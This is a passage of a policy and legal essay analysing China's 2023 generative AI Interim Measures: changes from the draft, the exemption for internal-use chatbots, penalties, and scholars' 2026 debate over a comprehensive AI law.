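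Article 3's principle of giving development and safety "equal weight" offers little guidance on specific cases. If a test kept one harmful chatbot in every fifty off the market but delayed the other 49 by three months, regulators couldn't tell from the principle whether the delay was worth it. Article 3 also doesn't say who decides when the seven issuing bodies disagree.

In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that trading efficiency, safety and innovation against one another has left AI legislation stuck, and that the law should aim at trustworthiness instead. But legislators would still have to decide how much testing makes a chatbot trustworthy, which involves much the same trade-offs. The CAC's specific changes to the draft are better evidence of how it weighed development against safety.

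### A chatbot for staff only

Suppose an insurer tunes an open-weight model on its claims manuals and gives the resulting chatbot to its 3,000 employees. Customers can't use it.

Under the draft, the insurer's obligations depended on how the disputed wording of Article 2 was read. On the broad reading, it had to apply for a security assessment, file its algorithm, collect its users' real identities and guarantee the truth of its training data. On the narrower and better reading, it had to do none of this, though a cautious legal department might still have delayed the project. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, still follows the broad reading, describing the draft as covering everything from development to the finished service.

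The final text expressly exempts the insurer. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, wrote that the change greatly reduces the burden on companies developing models and reassures those that use generative AI to make their own work more efficient.

The exemption depends on who uses the chatbot, so it ends when the insurer puts the same chatbot in its customer app. The insurer then becomes responsible for the output as its producer and must show that its tuning data came from a lawful source. A company that might later open its chatbot to customers therefore has good reason to keep records of its training data from the start.

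### Supervision, support and penalties

The final text adds commitments to "inclusive and prudent" regulation and to supervision by category and grade, which leave regulators a lot of discretion. The clearest current example of grading is the lighter registration for apps that call a model already on file.

Articles 5 and 6 set out support for the industry. The draft had one article of this kind, on home-grown innovation in basic technology. The final text adds shared computing power, public platforms for training data, cooperation between companies and universities, and Chinese participation in writing international rules. The articles use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "promote" and contain no budget or deadline, so a start-up that couldn't get access to a public data platform would have little to rely on in court.

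The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and allowed the authorities to end a service permanently. The final text removes both sanctions but keeps suspension. PwC reads this as a preference for guiding companies to correct their mistakes first. Removing the fines matters less than it seems, because a suspension would cost a large internet company far more than 100,000 yuan. The heavier statutory penalties also remain, including fines under the privacy statute of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

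Two smaller changes affect users. The draft required a provider to suspend or end its service to users who broke the law or violated business ethics or public morals. The final text limits this to illegal activity and lets the provider begin with a warning. The CAC also deleted a ban on profiling users based on what they type. This helps companies and somewhat weakens users' privacy, although the privacy statute still restricts profiling.

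The six additional signatories are harder to interpret. The planning agency and the science and industry ministries signed, which suggests that the industry's interests counted for more, but the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator signed too. Article 16 requires each body to manage generative AI within its own field, so a company may also have to satisfy more authorities.

### Should development be left free?

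The general argument for the softer text is that generative AI harms the public through services and existing laws cover any harm that arises elsewhere, so the state should regulate services and leave development free. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, made the case more urgently the day after the final text appeared, in an article for the magazine Caijing whose title called the failure to develop "the greatest insecurity".

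The premise about services is true of many familiar harms. A false accusation or a forged video does most of its damage once other people see it, and a model that never leaves a laboratory exposes the public to neither. But some harms arise in training. The training-data company that police penalised in 2025 had mishandled facial data before any chatbot could use it, and an author may have a claim against a developer who copies their book without permission, even if the model never reaches the market.

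Internal use can also hurt people. Procuratorate Daily reports a case from April 2026 in which a company turned a former employee into a digital double that went on "working". The insurer's chatbot might wrongly tell a claims handler that a policy excludes some treatment, and a customer who doesn't know the chatbot exists would then lose a valid claim.

Existing law covers these examples. Wu Xuan of Shanghai Normal University told the newspaper that an employee's voiceprint, face and distinctive way of speaking are personal information, which a company needs consent to collect. The insurer's customer can sue over the refused claim without proving anything about AI. The exemption therefore seems right for this kind of staff chatbot, because filing the algorithm with the CAC would have done little to help the customer.

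The premise about existing law is weaker where the victim can't see what happened or the law is unclear. Angela Huyue Zhang notes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Interim Measures largely repeat older laws and don't define infringement in training.

The Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes, published on 7 September 2026, also leaves gaps. In the state television programme 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained that liability under the opinion depends on fault and that open-source developers can be exempt. Shen's reason for the exemption is that they give their work away and can't control what others do with it. This is a fair reason not to make them pay for every misuse, but it leaves a victim fewer people to sue when a downloaded model causes harm.

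The exemption also leaves development less free than it appears, because providers can use contracts to pass their duties on to developers that don't serve the public. A provider must use base models with lawful sources, so it has reason to ask the developer for records and for a promise to pay if the data turn out to infringe someone's rights.

Customers' contracts with model developers might limit some upstream harm, but they are an uneven substitute for regulation. A small app company can't dictate terms to Alibaba, open-weight licences usually disclaim responsibility, and a laboratory that doesn't share its model has no customers to set conditions.

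The argument is weakest for a laboratory training a very capable model, which Article 2 treats in the same way as an insurer with a claims assistant because neither serves the public. If a model can do serious damage during testing, or after someone steals it, a rule that applies only once the public can use it comes too late. According to Procuratorate Daily, OpenAI slowed the expansion of its models in August 2026 because the risks had grown, so at least one leading developer thinks some risks call for action during development.

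Leaving development free is sound policy for ordinary models but not for the most capable ones. A more suitable test comes from Li Shuguang, the dean of Tianjin University's law school, who proposes that the law identify risks by what a system can do as well as by where people use it, according to China Science Daily's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026).

### Why the text became softer, and how lenient it is

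Angela Zhang, then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that the Chinese government softened the rules because it has little reason to regulate AI companies strictly. It invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. American restrictions on chip exports and the economic slump of 2023, when youth unemployment passed 20%, further weakened the case for strict regulation, and AI's social harms had not yet threatened political stability. To Zhang, the final text looks like a compromise after intense negotiation, in which officials who favoured development had more influence than those who wanted strict control.

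The economic part of this argument is persuasive. The account of the negotiations is an inference from the changed wording and the list of signatories. Sun and Zeng's explanation, that industry and lawyers gave useful feedback, would also fit those changes, and both explanations could be true.

Jia and Wang point out that the final text came out a day after the planning agency endorsed some of the big technology companies' projects and Premier Li Qiang encouraged the companies. But a CAC meeting had approved the measures seven weeks earlier, so that week's events may explain the publication date better than they explain the wording.

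Zhang also judges the result lenient and says it offers "little protective value to the Chinese public". In Zhang's account, the text serves mainly as a signal to reassure investors after the 2020 to 2022 crackdown on technology companies, which cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars. It also gives agencies and courts a reason to be lenient with AI companies. Zhang thinks this could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, at the risk that regulation falls behind the technology and accidents follow. The measures are only interim, however, which weakens the signal.

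The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* presents control as the main purpose of the final text, but says the revisions left room for development. Li Aijun, one of three contributors to a Huanqiu discussion, reads Article 14 as a kind of safe harbour for providers that remove illegal content and correct the fault. That reading is too generous, because Article 14 lists what a provider must do but doesn't say that doing it removes liability.

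These judgements conflict less than they seem, because they concern different meanings of 安全. The measures are strict on political content, and Zhang herself describes the security assessment as a licensing requirement that no other country had when she was writing. The measures are much more relaxed about copyright, accuracy and accidents. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* contrasts light regulation with the European Union's approach, which requires testing and approval before risky applications reach the market. China's approach is close to the European one for services that can shape public opinion, and close to light regulation for most others.

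Later practice fits this division. The Supreme People's Court's fault rule and open-source exemption are roughly what Zhang expected of the courts. By contrast, Procuratorate Daily reports that prosecutors in Shanghai took up the case of a model that would produce pictures of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes, on the grounds that the pictures damaged the military's image.

### The debate on an AI law in 2026

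In June 2023, between the two versions of the rules, China announced a plan for a general AI law, and The China Project reported that a first draft was due in late 2024. China still had no such law in November 2026. That month, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported, after a briefing by the planning agency, that the government would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law.

The official timetable for comprehensive AI legislation is loose. On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published their legislative plans for the year. According to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), the State Council wants faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase that also appears in Article 1 of the Interim Measures. The Standing Committee's plan calls for research and drafting, and for deliberation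 if circumstances allow.

Scholars disagree about how soon the law should come. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that China should continue with narrow rules until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules work. He mainly argues that AI's uses differ so much that a general law written too early would contain little but principles. He would put innovation first, using regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and tolerating honest mistakes. Yao Xu of Fudan University also favours small, fast steps, in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026).

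Li Shuguang wants a basic law now. Li argues that AI increasingly acts in the world as well as producing text, and that the law needs ways to identify AI agents, authorise them, record what they do and control them. Such agents expose a weakness in the 2023 scope rule. If the insurer's staff chatbot could also send payments and emails, it would affect outsiders directly but still fall outside the rule because it doesn't serve the public.

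Waiting to meet Zhi's first condition, full understanding, is risky because the technology changes every few months and the condition may never be met. But narrow rules are easier to correct, as the CAC showed in 2023 when it rewrote its draft within months. Zhi doesn't want to leave everything to such rules either, and would eventually move algorithm filing and security assessment into higher-ranking law.

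Scholars have already drafted possible AI laws. An early one is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and others. The professor who called the failure to develop the greatest insecurity helped write it, but it would still make developers liable in some circumstances, alongside providers and users. It would also allow training on copyrighted works in most cases.

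In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published version 1.0 of their proposed AI law. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the proposal protects users through specific provisions and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

The first two complaints deserve different answers. Merging the separate algorithm and service filings would save companies money without harming the public, if the merged filing gave officials the same information. But if a check before launch is removed, the authorities may learn of a fault only after it has hurt someone. That risk is reasonable for a tool that removes backgrounds from photographs, but much larger for a chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people.
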